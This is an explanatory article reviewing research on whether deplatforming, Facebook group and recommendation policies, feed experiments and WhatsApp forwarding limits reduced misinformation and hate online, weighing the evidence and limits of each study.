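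In *Study shows banning false information traffickers online can improve public discourse* (2024), the University of California, Riverside reports that users who had followed the banned accounts and stayed on Twitter also posted less misinformation. The study's panel included about 600 "super sharers", the most prolific 0.1% of misinformation sharers, and their number fell by more than half. About 650 people in the panel had shared QAnon material, but only about 200 still did two weeks after the ban. Many of those who disappeared had left Twitter voluntarily.

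McCabe and colleagues could not reliably estimate the size of the effect, because the attack and the news coverage of it would have changed what people posted in any case. Their data also end in February 2021.

The 2025 Twitter study covers the same bans, but only in tweets about vaccines. After the bans, the odds that such a tweet came from the community Twitter had targeted, the one around Trump's account, fell to 0.14 times the projection. Under the later five-strikes rule, those odds were still only 0.36 times the projection, but the odds for two nearby communities rose to 3.58 times the projection for right-wing influencers and 2.74 times for right-wing commentators.

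#### Hate organisations on Facebook

In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) studied six operations in which Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. Both worked for Meta, so they could measure what people saw, which the researchers in the vaccine studies could not. They followed 26,359 people who had viewed or engaged with the removed members' content.

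After the removals, the amount of hateful content these people saw fell by about 10%, from an average of 4.9 pieces a day. The fall remained when the researchers excluded everything the removed members had posted, so the audience was not simply replacing it with hateful material from other people. The quarter of the audience that had viewed the most content from the organisation reacted by viewing and posting more hateful material, but within two months this group had also fallen below its expected level.

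The causal evidence here is better than in either vaccine study. Facebook acted against each organisation when its investigators had gathered enough evidence, regardless of how the audience was behaving. Thomas and Wahedi could therefore use audiences that Facebook had not yet disrupted as a comparison. But their longest dataset covers only 73 days and excludes activity outside Facebook.

#### The Reddit bans

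In 2015 Reddit banned r/FatPeopleHate, a subreddit for mocking fat people, and CoonTown, a racist one. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) reports that Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that many members then left Reddit and that those who stayed used much less hate speech.

*The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (2018) describes how members of r/FatPeopleHate created replacement subreddits, which failed to restore the community. Members also began visiting r/fatlogic, an existing subreddit on a related theme, where moderators and other users limited their effect. The study concludes that a ban needs strong moderation in neighbouring communities to succeed. Subreddit moderators can turn newcomers away, but nobody on Twitter controls movement between communities.

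### Why the results differ

The studies measure different things. McCabe and colleagues counted links to misinformation sites, Thomas and Wahedi counted views of hateful content, and the vaccine studies measured engagement, retweets and shares of a conversation. As in the worked example, removals can eliminate most of the paths to a message but leave it available, so views can fall while engagement holds steady.

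Studies also differ in whether they count activity that moves elsewhere. According to the 2026 summary, when Reddit users who supported Trump and users from the "incel" community moved to websites of their own, fewer people took part, but some of the content became more extreme. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* reports a less favourable result for the removal of Parler, an entire fringe social network. Its users became more active on other fringe networks, and their total activity on such networks did not significantly decrease, although a study confined to Parler would have recorded a complete success.

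Differences in timing explain less of the disagreement between studies than they first seem to. An effect that lasted a few weeks and then wore off would reconcile McCabe and colleagues with the longer Twitter study, but Thomas and Wahedi found that the most committed users got worse before they got better. Buntain and Snegovaya (2025) found the same order in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, using two years of tweets from 1,778 people who had answered a political survey. After the January 2021 bans, these people began sharing news from more extreme sources, but over the following year they drifted back towards the centre. Matched Reddit users showed no such drift. Conservative respondents were more likely to have stopped using Twitter by the end, which may account for some of the change.

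The way a company carries out removals probably matters more. Facebook removed the core of each hate organisation in one operation, so nobody was left to tell returning members where to meet. This is like the version of the worked example where all the venues disappear together and extra paths offer no protection. Twitter's five-strikes rule removed accounts one at a time over almost 21 months, which gave others time to take over their audiences. But sudden removal isn't always enough, since neighbouring communities still grew after the sudden bans of January 2021.

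Demand also differs from one community to another. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, compared r/FatPeopleHate with GreatAwakening, a subreddit for QAnon supporters. Reddit banned both, and some members of each moved to Voat, a similar website. The QAnon supporters were more likely to rebuild their connections there. Both groups made the same move, so Reddit's structure can't explain the difference. Vaccine sceptics in 2021 had a cause, a constant supply of news and many sympathisers, while much of a hate organisation's audience had only come across its posts in passing.

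### Does the theory predict these results or only fit them?

The ranking of trees, layered hierarchies and networks is older than the platform studies, so nobody designed it to fit their results. As the ranking implies, the bans on Reddit worked fairly well and the vaccine policy on Twitter appears to have worked badly. Facebook's vaccine policy had mixed results, which fits a place in the middle of the ranking.

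The theory is less able to explain results from a single platform. Facebook had the same basic structure when it removed hate organisations as when it removed vaccine misinformation. The first policy reduced what people saw, but the second did not clearly reduce engagement. Structure may determine how hard moderation is in general, but it can't explain why one removal succeeds and another fails on the same platform.

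Researchers can also draw a platform in more than one way. Reddit is a tree only if its users are left out. Many users belong to several subreddits and can carry a link from one to another, so including them adds far more paths. *Flexibility Multipliers* (2016), an earlier test of the theory on computer programs, had the same problem. The measures of flexibility and control behaved as predicted when the researchers mapped the order in which a program's parts run, but the relationship was the opposite of what they expected when they mapped which parts depend on which.

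In *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026) tried to test the ranking of platforms by simulating 10,000 users on four structures. They added TikTok as a network in which every user can reach every other. On each structure, they compared a feed that shows the newest posts first with one that shows the most popular. The theory implies that the choice of feed should matter more on a more flexible structure. The choice made no difference on the simulated Reddit and a modest difference on Facebook and Twitter. The difference was largest on TikTok, where the popularity feed multiplied the average number of people who saw a post by about six. Results for Facebook and Twitter barely differed, which the researchers attribute to the small size of the simulation.

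The result for Reddit may depend heavily on how the simulation was built. The simulated Reddit had only 2,000 links between users and groups, while the simulated Twitter had more than 2 million links. If each link is one membership, at least 8,000 of the 10,000 Reddit users belonged to no group, and no ranking method could have changed what they saw. The simulation also contains no removals, so it supports the general claim that structure matters but doesn't test whether structure defeats moderation.

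The supplement to the 2025 Twitter study contains a simulation of moderation that implied removals would work less well on Twitter than on Facebook, but the researchers published it alongside the results it was meant to explain. A stronger test would be to state the expected outcome first, then apply the same kind of removal to the same topic on several platforms and measure the same thing on each. Broniatowski and colleagues have made one such forecast, that Bluesky and Mastodon "may face similar difficulties" because they share Twitter's structure. They have not said how large the difficulties should be, so almost any result short of complete success would fit the forecast.

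## How did Facebook groups and recommendations spread harm that broke few rules?

Facebook's groups let organisers recruit people faster than moderators could close the groups, and its feed showed people pages they had never followed. Much of this material broke no rule, so deleting violations more efficiently would have left it in place. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Facebook's own staff, who could see data on invitations and views that outside researchers usually can't.

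### One movement, judged group by group

On 3 November 2020, the night of the US presidential election, a pro-Trump activist named Kylie Jane Kremer created a Facebook group called Stop the Steal, which promoted the false claim that Donald Trump's opponents were stealing the election. According to BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20*, the group gained more than 300,000 members within 24 hours. Facebook's staff noticed a lot of hate speech and incitement to violence in the comments, and the company removed the group on 5 November. Supporters quickly started others.

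An internal task force studied what happened next and shared its findings with colleagues in March 2021. BuzzFeed News later published the full text. The task force said that staff had assessed each group and page separately and could remove one only after it passed a threshold of violations. They could do little about single posts and comments "because they individually tended not to violate". Staff recognised the groups as one movement only after Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

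Many Stop the Steal groups contained violations. BuzzFeed News reports that nearly 43% had at least five pieces of content that Facebook classed as violence and incitement, compared with 0.89% of all groups on civic topics. More than 4% had at least five comments with white supremacist terms, compared with 0.13%. Better enforcement would therefore have removed some of the worst material, but it would have had less effect on the claim of a stolen election, because Facebook had few policies on attempts to delegitimise an election. Staff also classified Stop the Steal differently from the later "Storm the Capitol" events, and the task force wrote that this prevented them from counting strikes.

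Removed groups were easy to replace. Facebook's researchers warned in August 2020 that administrators of rule-breaking groups regularly set up spare groups and told members to join them in case the first one closed, according to Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook*. On 8 January 2021, BuzzFeed News counted 66 active Stop the Steal groups. The largest had 14,000 members, far fewer than the original group. The removals may have split the audience, or Facebook may have already closed larger replacements.

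### Who did the inviting?

Invitations brought in 67% of the people who joined Stop the Steal groups. 0.3% of inviters sent 30% of the invitations, and each of these "super-inviters" had invited more than 500 people. If people accepted their invitations as often as anyone else's, super-inviters brought in about a fifth of all new members (0.67 × 0.30 = 0.20).

Press accounts sometimes give super-inviters a larger role than the task force did. BuzzFeed News credits 137 of them with recruiting 67% of the members of the biggest groups. In the task force's text, 137 is the number of super-inviters in the largest group, and 67% is the share of joins that came from invitations of any kind.

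The super-inviters in that largest group appear to have worked together. Of the 137, 88 also administered other Stop the Steal groups. Of the same 137, 73% had more than half of their friend requests rejected, which suggests they were approaching strangers. The task force also thought 125 of them had probably hidden where they lived.

However, the movement also had support that a few organisers didn't create. A third of new members joined without an invitation, and 82% of inviters invited fewer than ten people, so most inviters behaved like ordinary supporters telling their friends. Super-inviters may still have contributed more than a fifth of the growth indirectly, since their recruits could invite others and a large group is easier to find.

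#### Why the invitation caps helped only partly

Facebook had seen the same pattern earlier in 2020, when groups opposed to pandemic quarantines grew rapidly through invitations. It then limited each person to 100 invitations a day. As Stop the Steal grew, Facebook added a limit of 30 an hour, but only for people adding friends they had made less than three days earlier to certain groups less than a week old. Michigan Public describes this as a cut in the daily limit from 100 to 30, which would have been much stricter.

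The task force concluded that the limits worked "only to a certain extent" and that the groups still grew substantially. The groups could keep growing because 137 people can still send 13,700 invitations a day under the daily cap, and each of them can invite 500 people in five days. Someone subject to both limits could use up the daily allowance in less than four hours. The 82% of inviters who invited fewer than ten people would not have reached either limit.

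A cap on each person's invitations also doesn't limit how many people send them, so a movement with many willing recruiters can grow quickly while everyone stays within the rules. The task force didn't estimate how fast the groups would have grown without the caps, so the caps may have prevented a good deal of growth even if they looked like a failure.

### No policy for real people acting together

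Facebook had a policy against "coordinated inauthentic behavior", such as networks of fake accounts posing as unconnected people. But most Stop the Steal administrators used their real identities, though some had returned after earlier removals. "We have little policy around coordinated authentic harm," the task force wrote. It attributed the harm to the movement as a whole, which made hatred and false claims about the election seem normal, even though each member was entitled to express an opinion.

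Joan Donovan, who researched media manipulation at Harvard University, told BuzzFeed News that Facebook should have expected this. Trump's adviser Roger Stone had used the slogan in 2016, and supporters had promoted the idea openly for months before the election. Donovan thought the company relied too heavily on inauthenticity as its test for taking action.

Writing a better test is difficult, because legitimate movements grow in similar ways. If Facebook restricted any group that gained thousands of members through invitations from a few connected people, it would restrict Stop the Steal, but also volunteers organising help after a flood. The task force acknowledged that a democratic or human rights movement might use the same techniques. It proposed treating rapid growth as a warning sign only when a group also had high levels of hate speech or incitement.

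To find such networks, the task force identified 6,450 people who posted heavily about Stop the Steal. Of these, 4,025 were directly connected, meaning they had exchanged messages or reacted to one another's posts. The task force then added people who had interacted with them and used similar language. Members of this wider network produced 31% more violent or inciting content and 33% more hate speech than the community around them. People with many connections inside the network produced 98% more violent or inciting content.

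These figures are less conclusive than they look because the researchers chose people who discussed the same subject, and such people usually interact with one another. A search for a football club's most enthusiastic supporters would also find a connected network. The higher levels of hate speech and incitement are better evidence of harm, but restricting the whole network would still affect members who had posted neither.

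After the attack, Facebook removed content containing the phrase "stop the steal" under its existing policy on coordinating harm. This suggests that it could have banned the slogan in November, and that the failure was partly in how the rules were written. But the task force noted that in November it was hard to tell an organised campaign from the fears of confused voters. One of the movement's leaders, Ali Alexander, also avoided detection by choosing his words carefully and posting in Stories, which disappear after a day.

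#### The Patriot Party

Facebook tried a broader approach with the Patriot Party, an attempt by Trump supporters to form a new political party. When Facebook closed a group, it temporarily restricted the features of other groups that many of its former members then joined. It also restricted super-inviters and prolific posters from the closed groups. The task force credited these measures with stopping the Patriot Party before it spread widely.

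The Patriot Party might have remained small anyway. Stop the Steal had famous supporters who were reluctant to leave the Republican Party, and only 1.1% of the members of restricted or removed Stop the Steal groups joined a Patriot Party group that Facebook also acted against. The task force wondered whether action against Stop the Steal had helped the Patriot Party by weakening its competitor.

#### Facebook's reply

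Facebook told BuzzFeed News that the document was "not a definitive report" and came from one of many teams studying the period. It said it had labelled candidates' posts with vote counts, removed the original group and suspended Trump. Its spokesman Andy Stone later told reporters that the attackers and those who encouraged them were responsible for the violence.

The task force wrote that movements that had grown on Facebook "helped incite the Capitol Insurrection", though it also wrote that they were not directly mobilising people for violence offline. Some coverage overstates how directly the task force blamed Facebook for the attack. Michigan Public, for example, applies the quoted words to Facebook itself.

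### Pages that most of their audience had never followed

In October 2019, Jeff Allen, then a data scientist at Facebook, finished an internal study of "troll farms", organised groups that publish provocative material on social networks. Those he studied operated mainly from Kosovo and Macedonia. Their pages reached 140 million US users a month, 75% of whom had never followed any of the pages, according to MIT Technology Review's *Troll farms reached 140 million Americans a month on Facebook*.

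Troll farms ran Facebook pages that posed as communities of Americans. Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021) reports that they ran all of the 15 largest pages for Christian Americans and 10 of the 15 largest for Black Americans. Their Christian pages together reached about 75 million users a month, 20 times the audience of the next largest Christian page, according to Evangelical Focus' *Eastern European trolls controlled large US Christian Facebook pages*.

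Troll farms built these audiences largely by finding posts that already had high engagement and publishing them as their own, as the computer scientist Menczer (2021) explains in *Facebook's algorithms fueled massive foreign propaganda campaigns during the 2020 election*. Ranking by engagement normally involves some luck, because the software may amplify a new post based on its first few reactions, which are a poor guide to its quality. A troll farm avoids much of that uncertainty by choosing material that has already succeeded.

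Facebook's design also rewarded repetition. Publishing an article on several pages could get up to twice as many people to click on it, according to *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation* (Hao, 2021). Most of the people running these pages apparently wanted advertising income, and on an ordinary day they might post celebrity news or pictures of animals.

Page operators can build an audience with posts that give a moderator nothing to remove, then use that audience to spread content that breaks the rules. Hao describes an analysis by the research firm Graphika of clickbait pages and groups that Facebook took down in Myanmar in October 2020. They mostly published celebrity gossip, but during crises they spread political propaganda and anti-Muslim rhetoric. Dozens of the pages had more than a million followers.

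#### What the 75% figure means

Allen blamed Facebook for the troll farms' reach, writing that "it is our platform that is choosing" to give them that reach. News accounts usually say that a recommendation system pushed the posts into people's feeds, which suggests that Facebook selected posts from pages the user had no connection to.

The feed probably worked differently. According to González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, the feed in 2020 showed only advertisements and posts from a user's friends, groups and the accounts they followed. If that was also true in 2019, most people who had never followed a troll farm's page saw its posts because someone they knew had reshared them or someone had shared them in a group they belonged to. Facebook's software still ranked these posts, but their reach would then have depended on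 resharing too, and stopping recommendations of unfamiliar pages would not have ended it.

The monthly total also doesn't show how much of this material each person saw. Someone who scrolled past one copied joke in October counts the same as someone who read the pages every day.

Facebook said that it was already investigating these networks when Allen wrote the study and had since created teams and policies to deal with them. David Agranovich, who directed its work against global threats, described the operators as financially motivated spammers rather than political influence operations. That is a fair correction to claims that the pages were mainly foreign propaganda, but it does less to answer Allen's concern that anyone could use the same methods. Five of the pages were still active when MIT Technology Review prepared its story in 2021.

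### Groups that Facebook suggested

Facebook also suggested groups directly. In 2020, the Wall Street Journal reported on a 2016 internal presentation in which a Facebook researcher had found that the company's recommendation tools led to 64% of all joins to extremist groups. The news agency AFP says the research concerned German political groups, so the figure shouldn't be read as an estimate for Facebook as a whole. Facebook replied that it had learned a lot since 2016 and had strengthened its policies and efforts to limit harmful content.

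The 64% figure shows how people arrived, but not how many would have joined without a suggestion. Recommendation software looks for groups that a person is likely to want, so some of these people might have searched for a similar group or accepted a friend's invitation. Others would probably never have known the group existed. To measure the difference, Facebook would have to withhold the suggestions from some users at random and compare how often they joined with how often other users did.

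In 2019, a Facebook employee tested the site's recommendations by creating an account for "Carol Smith", an imaginary conservative mother in the southern United States, and following mainstream pages such as those of Fox News and Trump. According to Michigan Public, Facebook was recommending more partisan groups within two days, and within a week it suggested a page promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory. One account can't show how often this happened to real users, but it does show that Facebook could recommend extreme material to people who hadn't searched for it.

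Before the 2020 election, Facebook tried to stop suggesting political groups. Stop the Steal grew anyway, mostly through invitations. This fits the theory that closing one path in a flexible structure leaves others open, though Facebook may not have blocked every suggestion. The two cases come from different countries and years, so comparing the 64% and 67% figures can't establish that invitations replaced recommendations.

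### Why content near the line can do well

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (2018) that, according to the company's research, people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking the rules, even when they later say they didn't like it. He reported this pattern for almost every category of content, including revealing photographs that stop just short of nudity.

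If this is right, a ranking system that rewards engagement gives people a reason to publish the most provocative material the rules permit. A stricter rule wouldn't remove that incentive. Zuckerberg wrote that engagement seemed to rise near the line wherever the company drew it, so a tighter ban would make slightly milder material the new borderline content.

Zuckerberg proposed making borderline content less visible, which would reverse the reward for posting it. To do this, the company's software must detect content that is almost forbidden, which is probably harder than detecting clear violations. The company must also limit the reach of posts that its own rules allow.

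The claim is plausible, but Zuckerberg illustrated it with a curve that had no numbers on it, so readers can't tell how steeply engagement rises or how much the pattern varies between subjects. The pattern is also an average, and plenty of harmless content attracts more engagement than plenty of borderline content. People may be reacting to shocking, sexual or frightening material, which companies also tend to restrict, rather than to how close a post comes to breaking the rules.

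### The effect of vaccine stories that broke no rule

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how much harm permitted content can do. (This is Jennifer Allen, not the Jeff Allen who studied troll farms.) They compared links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation with unflagged links that suggested COVID-19 vaccines were harmful. They defined a link's impact by combining how persuasive it was with how many people saw it.

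In experiments with 18,725 participants, the researchers showed people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured the effect on their intention to get vaccinated. The best predictor of that effect was how strongly a headline implied that the vaccine damaged people's health. The researchers then used ratings from other participants and a language-processing model to predict the effect of 13,206 links that were popular on Facebook from January to March 2021. They combined each prediction with Facebook's data on views.

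| | Flagged misinformation | Unflagged vaccine-sceptical links |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect when seen | Larger | Smaller |
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Estimated fall in vaccination intention, per US Facebook user | 0.05 percentage points | 2.28 percentage points |

CIDRAP reports that flagged links received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links, which explains most of the 46-fold difference in impact. False claims about the vaccine lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by about 1.5 percentage points. But the flagged links' 8.7 million views, spread over 233 million US users, average only 0.037 views per user. Multiplying the two figures gives an average fall of about 0.06 points, close to the published estimate.

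The most viewed story was a Chicago Tribune article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), it received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline on social media don't open the story. A rule against false statements would not have covered the article, because the doctor had died and officials were investigating.

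Flagged links may have had few views partly because moderation worked. Facebook reduced the distribution of posts that fact-checkers rated false, and the flagged stories might have reached many more people without that policy. The 46-fold difference therefore means that, with fact-checking in place, most of the estimated remaining harm came from stories nobody had flagged, not that fact-checking was wasted effort.

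The size of that harm is uncertain. The experiments measured what people intended to do shortly after reading a headline, whereas the estimate covers real users who saw many headlines over three months. A second or third alarming headline may have less effect than the first. The researchers' calculation that up to 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated without this content was exploratory. The data also include only links, so they leave out photographs and personal stories posted without one.

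Jennifer Allen suggested that platforms first review content from the accounts with the most followers. That would focus reviewers on the posts with the greatest reach, but they would still have to decide what to do with an accurate story under an alarming headline. Her co-author David Rand put some of the responsibility on editors, who should ask whether a headline is true and whether it will mislead readers.

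### Misinformation that passed from friend to friend

Misinformation on Facebook during the 2020 election started mainly with individual users rather than with groups and pages. González-Bailón and colleagues, some of whom worked for Meta, examined about a billion posts that US adults had reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. They had detailed data on the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares. Fact-checkers had rated about 114,000 of these false, and 89% of those came from users posting on their own profiles.

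The researchers traced each post as a tree, with the original at the root and a branch for every reshare. Posts from pages usually spread widely in a few steps, because many followers reshare directly from the source. Misinformation tended to travel through longer chains, from friend to friend, and more slowly. The researchers measured this difference with a score for "structural virality":

v(T) = 1 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j)

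Here *n* is the number of posts in the tree, including the original, and *d*(*i*, *j*) is the number of steps between posts *i* and *j*. The sum covers every ordered pair, so *v*(*T*) is the average distance between posts. The score is 1.8 if nine people reshare directly from the original, and about 3.7 if the nine reshares form a single chain.

False posts that began on pages were still more likely to reach a large audience. Of these, 10.6% reached at least 100,000 views, compared with 2.7% of those that began with users. But users started so many more false posts that they probably account for at least two thirds of those that reached 100,000 views. This estimate combines users' 89% share of false posts with the two percentages and assumes that pages started all the rest, which can only overstate the pages' share.

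Facebook's penalties may explain why individual users played such a large part in spreading misinformation. Facebook showed fewer people the later posts of any page that received two misinformation strikes within 90 days, or any group that received three, but users faced no equivalent penalty. González-Bailón and colleagues argue that this gap made personal sharing the easiest way to spread it, and that less than 1% of users were responsible for most of the misinformation.

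Facebook penalised groups and pages, but most of the misinformation in the study spread through people's own profiles. Misinformation therefore didn't depend mainly on groups and pages, though the finding still supports the broader argument that a service's design can undermine its policies. However, the penalty was in force throughout the study, so the researchers couldn't compare behaviour with and without it. People may also have had other reasons for posting on their own profiles, such as wanting to persuade people they knew.

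The data probably understate the role of groups and pages. Michigan Public reports that Facebook's fact-checking programme did not cover posts in private groups, where people saw most political content in groups. Fact-checkers also couldn't rate politicians' own statements on their pages. The study counts reshares of posts rated false, so it provides little evidence of how Stop the Steal groups recruited members or how opinions that broke no rule became normal within them.

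Facebook could reduce this kind of spread when it intervened more forcefully. Views of widely shared misinformation fell from roughly 50 million a day in July to almost none just before the election, as the company introduced emergency measures. Views jumped the day after the vote, fell again, and rose in December after Facebook withdrew many of the measures. The researchers think moderation is the simplest explanation, since interest in politics should have been rising before an election. They asked Meta for more details of what it had done and when, but did not receive them.

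In May 2021, Facebook expanded its penalties for repeatedly sharing misinformation to cover individual users. González-Bailón and colleagues propose using that change to test whether the earlier lack of such penalties for users explains the long chains of personal sharing. If it does, those chains should have become less common after the change.

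## Do changes to a platform's design work better than rules on content?

Some design changes have sharply reduced the spread of messages and videos, but they also limit harmless material, and at least one increased the amount of unreliable content people saw. In large experiments that researchers ran with Meta during the 2020 US election, none of the changes measurably altered people's political attitudes.

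Facebook's caps on group invitations were a design change too, but nobody measured how fast the groups would have grown without them. Randomised experiments avoid this problem.

### Two experiments on the Facebook feed

In autumn 2020, Meta let outside academics test changes to Facebook and Instagram on users who had agreed to take part. Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton University, led two of the studies, which *Science* published in 2023. Each involved about 23,000 Facebook users and lasted three months, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

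One experiment removed all reshared posts from some participants' feeds, which should reduce viral falsehoods without anyone deciding which posts are false. The other replaced Facebook's ranking with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Reactions then have no effect on a post's rank, a much bigger change than Facebook's decision to stop counting "angry" reactions.

The table compares each group with participants who kept the ordinary feed. Most of the figures come from the research team's summary, *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (University of Texas at Austin). The figure for time spent without reshares comes from Iyer (2023), *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

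| Outcome on Facebook | Reshares removed | Newest posts first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of feed from untrustworthy sources | 30.6% lower | 68.8% higher |
| Share of feed about politics | Nearly 20% lower | 15.2% higher |
| Time spent | About 5% lower | About 21% lower |
| News knowledge | Lower | No significant change |
| Political polarisation | No significant change | No significant change |

Removing reshares cut posts from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, but those sources supplied only 2.6% of the average feed, so the cut amounted to about eight posts in every thousand. It also reduced political news by more than half and left participants knowing less about the news. Guess explained that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so on balance reshares keep people better informed.

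Other posts filled the space left by the reshares. Iyer reports that friends' posts fell by 10 percentage points as a share of the feed, while posts from groups rose by 8 points and posts from pages by 2. A company worried about groups like Stop the Steal might not want to replace friends' posts with posts from groups.

The chronological feed reduced uncivil posts by 43% but increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 69%. The increase is probably because sorting by time removes Facebook's penalties for repeatedly sharing misinformation along with its reward for engagement. Participants spent 21% less time on Facebook, but if they saw posts at the usual rate, the total number from untrustworthy sources still rose by about a third (1.69 × 0.79 = 1.34).

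Both experiments changed participants' feeds but not their friends' feeds. A participant with a chronological feed could still see posts that friends had found in a ranked feed and passed on. Removing reshares for everyone might have a larger effect than the experiment suggests, because much of the misinformation on Facebook travelled through long chains of friends, and removing reshares would break those chains.

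### Was the ordinary feed ordinary?

Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's feed around the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported these "break-glass" measures, which changed the feed their study used for comparison. Readers might therefore conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation better than it does.

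Bagchi and colleagues counted views of news links in a separate Meta dataset. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of views going to untrustworthy sites was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. They concluded that the emergency measures could explain a considerable part of the gap between the ranked and chronological feeds.

Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. In the table, this gap appears as 68.8% more in the chronological feed. To estimate roughly how much of the gap came from the emergency measures, suppose they reduced such content by 24% in the ranked feed and had no effect on the chronological one. If the measures applied throughout the experiment, the gap without them would have been about 22% (1 − 0.591/0.76). If they applied only from 3 November, for 51 of the experiment's 91 days, it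 would have been about 32%.

So the objection makes the result smaller but probably doesn't reverse it. The correction is uncertain, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and Bagchi and colleagues compared one period with another without a control group. Meta also hasn't published the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes.

The emergency measures may also have restricted a lot of legitimate political discussion. One was a "virality circuit breaker", intended to slow the spread of misinformation. González-Bailón and colleagues found that the number of widely reshared false posts fell by about 90% between July and the start of December 2020. But the number of widely reshared political posts also fell by about 70%, compared with about 30% for posts of all kinds.

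González-Bailón and colleagues classify the measures as content moderation. Facebook introduced many of them at once, so their combined effect doesn't show which ones worked. González-Bailón and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Bandy and Diakopoulos, which found that one measure meant to make credible news sources more visible had minimal effects.

Ranking changes can also affect news outside elections. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes a later decline in news visibility on Facebook to changes in its algorithm.

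### Why attitudes did not change

Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the 2020 project, said they did not know why people's attitudes stayed the same. Three months may have been too short, or people may have formed their views over years of using these platforms and many other sources of information. Another experiment in the project reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, with no measurable effect on eight political attitudes.

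Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, reported an experiment from the same period with nearly 16,000 participants. For half of them, the researchers hid posts from sources that Meta's fact-checking partners had caught publishing falsehoods at least twice. This group saw about 70% less from these sources in their feeds, but none of the ten outcomes measured on each platform changed, including belief in false claims and the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

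The change was small for most people. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney points out in the university's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that it removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day. About 23% of Facebook users received nearly 80% of the content from untrustworthy sources. The heaviest consumers didn't change their attitudes either, though the estimates for them are less precise. The experiment also left out misleading posts that no fact-checker had flagged, which caused most of the estimated damage for COVID-19 vaccines.

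Rizoiu notes that paying people to log off barely changed their attitudes in the short run. That experiment lasted six weeks, and if that long without Facebook hardly affects a person's politics, hiding three posts a day is unlikely to do so either. Attitudes are therefore a poor basis for choosing between design changes and removals, since even a successful removal policy would probably not change them much.

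Surveys of average attitudes would also miss some serious harms. A feed that helps a few hundred people organise an attack could leave the average user's opinions unchanged. University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media* quotes Magdalena Wojcieszak, who worked on the 2020 studies, as saying that people who encounter unreliable content often already hold strong views and may seek it out. This would help explain why hiding such content didn't change their minds, but the content could still affect what they do.

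Educating users instead of changing the feed did no better in one large trial. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* describes an experiment in which some Twitter users saw an "inoculation" video, meant to help them resist misinformation. Links to unreliable sites appeared in 0.47% of the link-sharing tweets from people who had been shown the video, the same percentage as for people who had not.

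### Limiting forwarding on WhatsApp

WhatsApp can't moderate private messages by reading them, because it encrypts them so that only the people in a chat can see the contents. But the app can recognise a message that people have forwarded many times, which it marks with double arrows, so it can limit further forwarding without judging what the message says.

Early versions of WhatsApp let people send a message to as many as 256 chats at once. The company later cut the forwarding limit to 20 and then to five, and it reported that total forwards worldwide fell by 25% after it set limits. On 7 April 2020, it announced a limit of one chat at a time for messages that had already been forwarded many times. Within about two weeks, the number of "highly forwarded" messages had fallen by 70%, according to the company's statement in The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards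 after applying limits* (2020).

The 70% figure counts all highly forwarded messages, whether true or false, so it doesn't show how much misinformation people received. It also covers the first weeks of the pandemic, when people's messaging habits were changing quickly. People can still forward a message to one chat after another, and they might avoid the forwarding count by copying the text into a new message.

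#### Slower spread or less spread?

Before WhatsApp introduced the one-chat limit, de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated the effect of the five-chat limit. They collected messages from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and mapped which groups had members in common. They then modelled a false message as an infection:

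1. One randomly chosen person forwards the message to several groups, up to the limit.
2. Everyone in those groups is now exposed to it.
3. Each exposed person has some probability of forwarding it to other groups, again up to the limit.
4. The process repeats until the message stops spreading or has reached everyone.

Limits on forwarding slowed the spread about tenfold, and up to a hundredfold compared with the original limit of 256. But a highly contagious message still reached almost the whole network.

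This result comes partly from the basic model's assumption that people never lose interest. Someone who doesn't forward a message in one round may do so in the next, so a limit can do little except delay the spread. To make the model more realistic, the researchers also gave messages a limited lifetime. Under the five-chat limit, a message that lasted 100 rounds still reached more than half of users, and one that lasted 150 usually reached nearly all of them.

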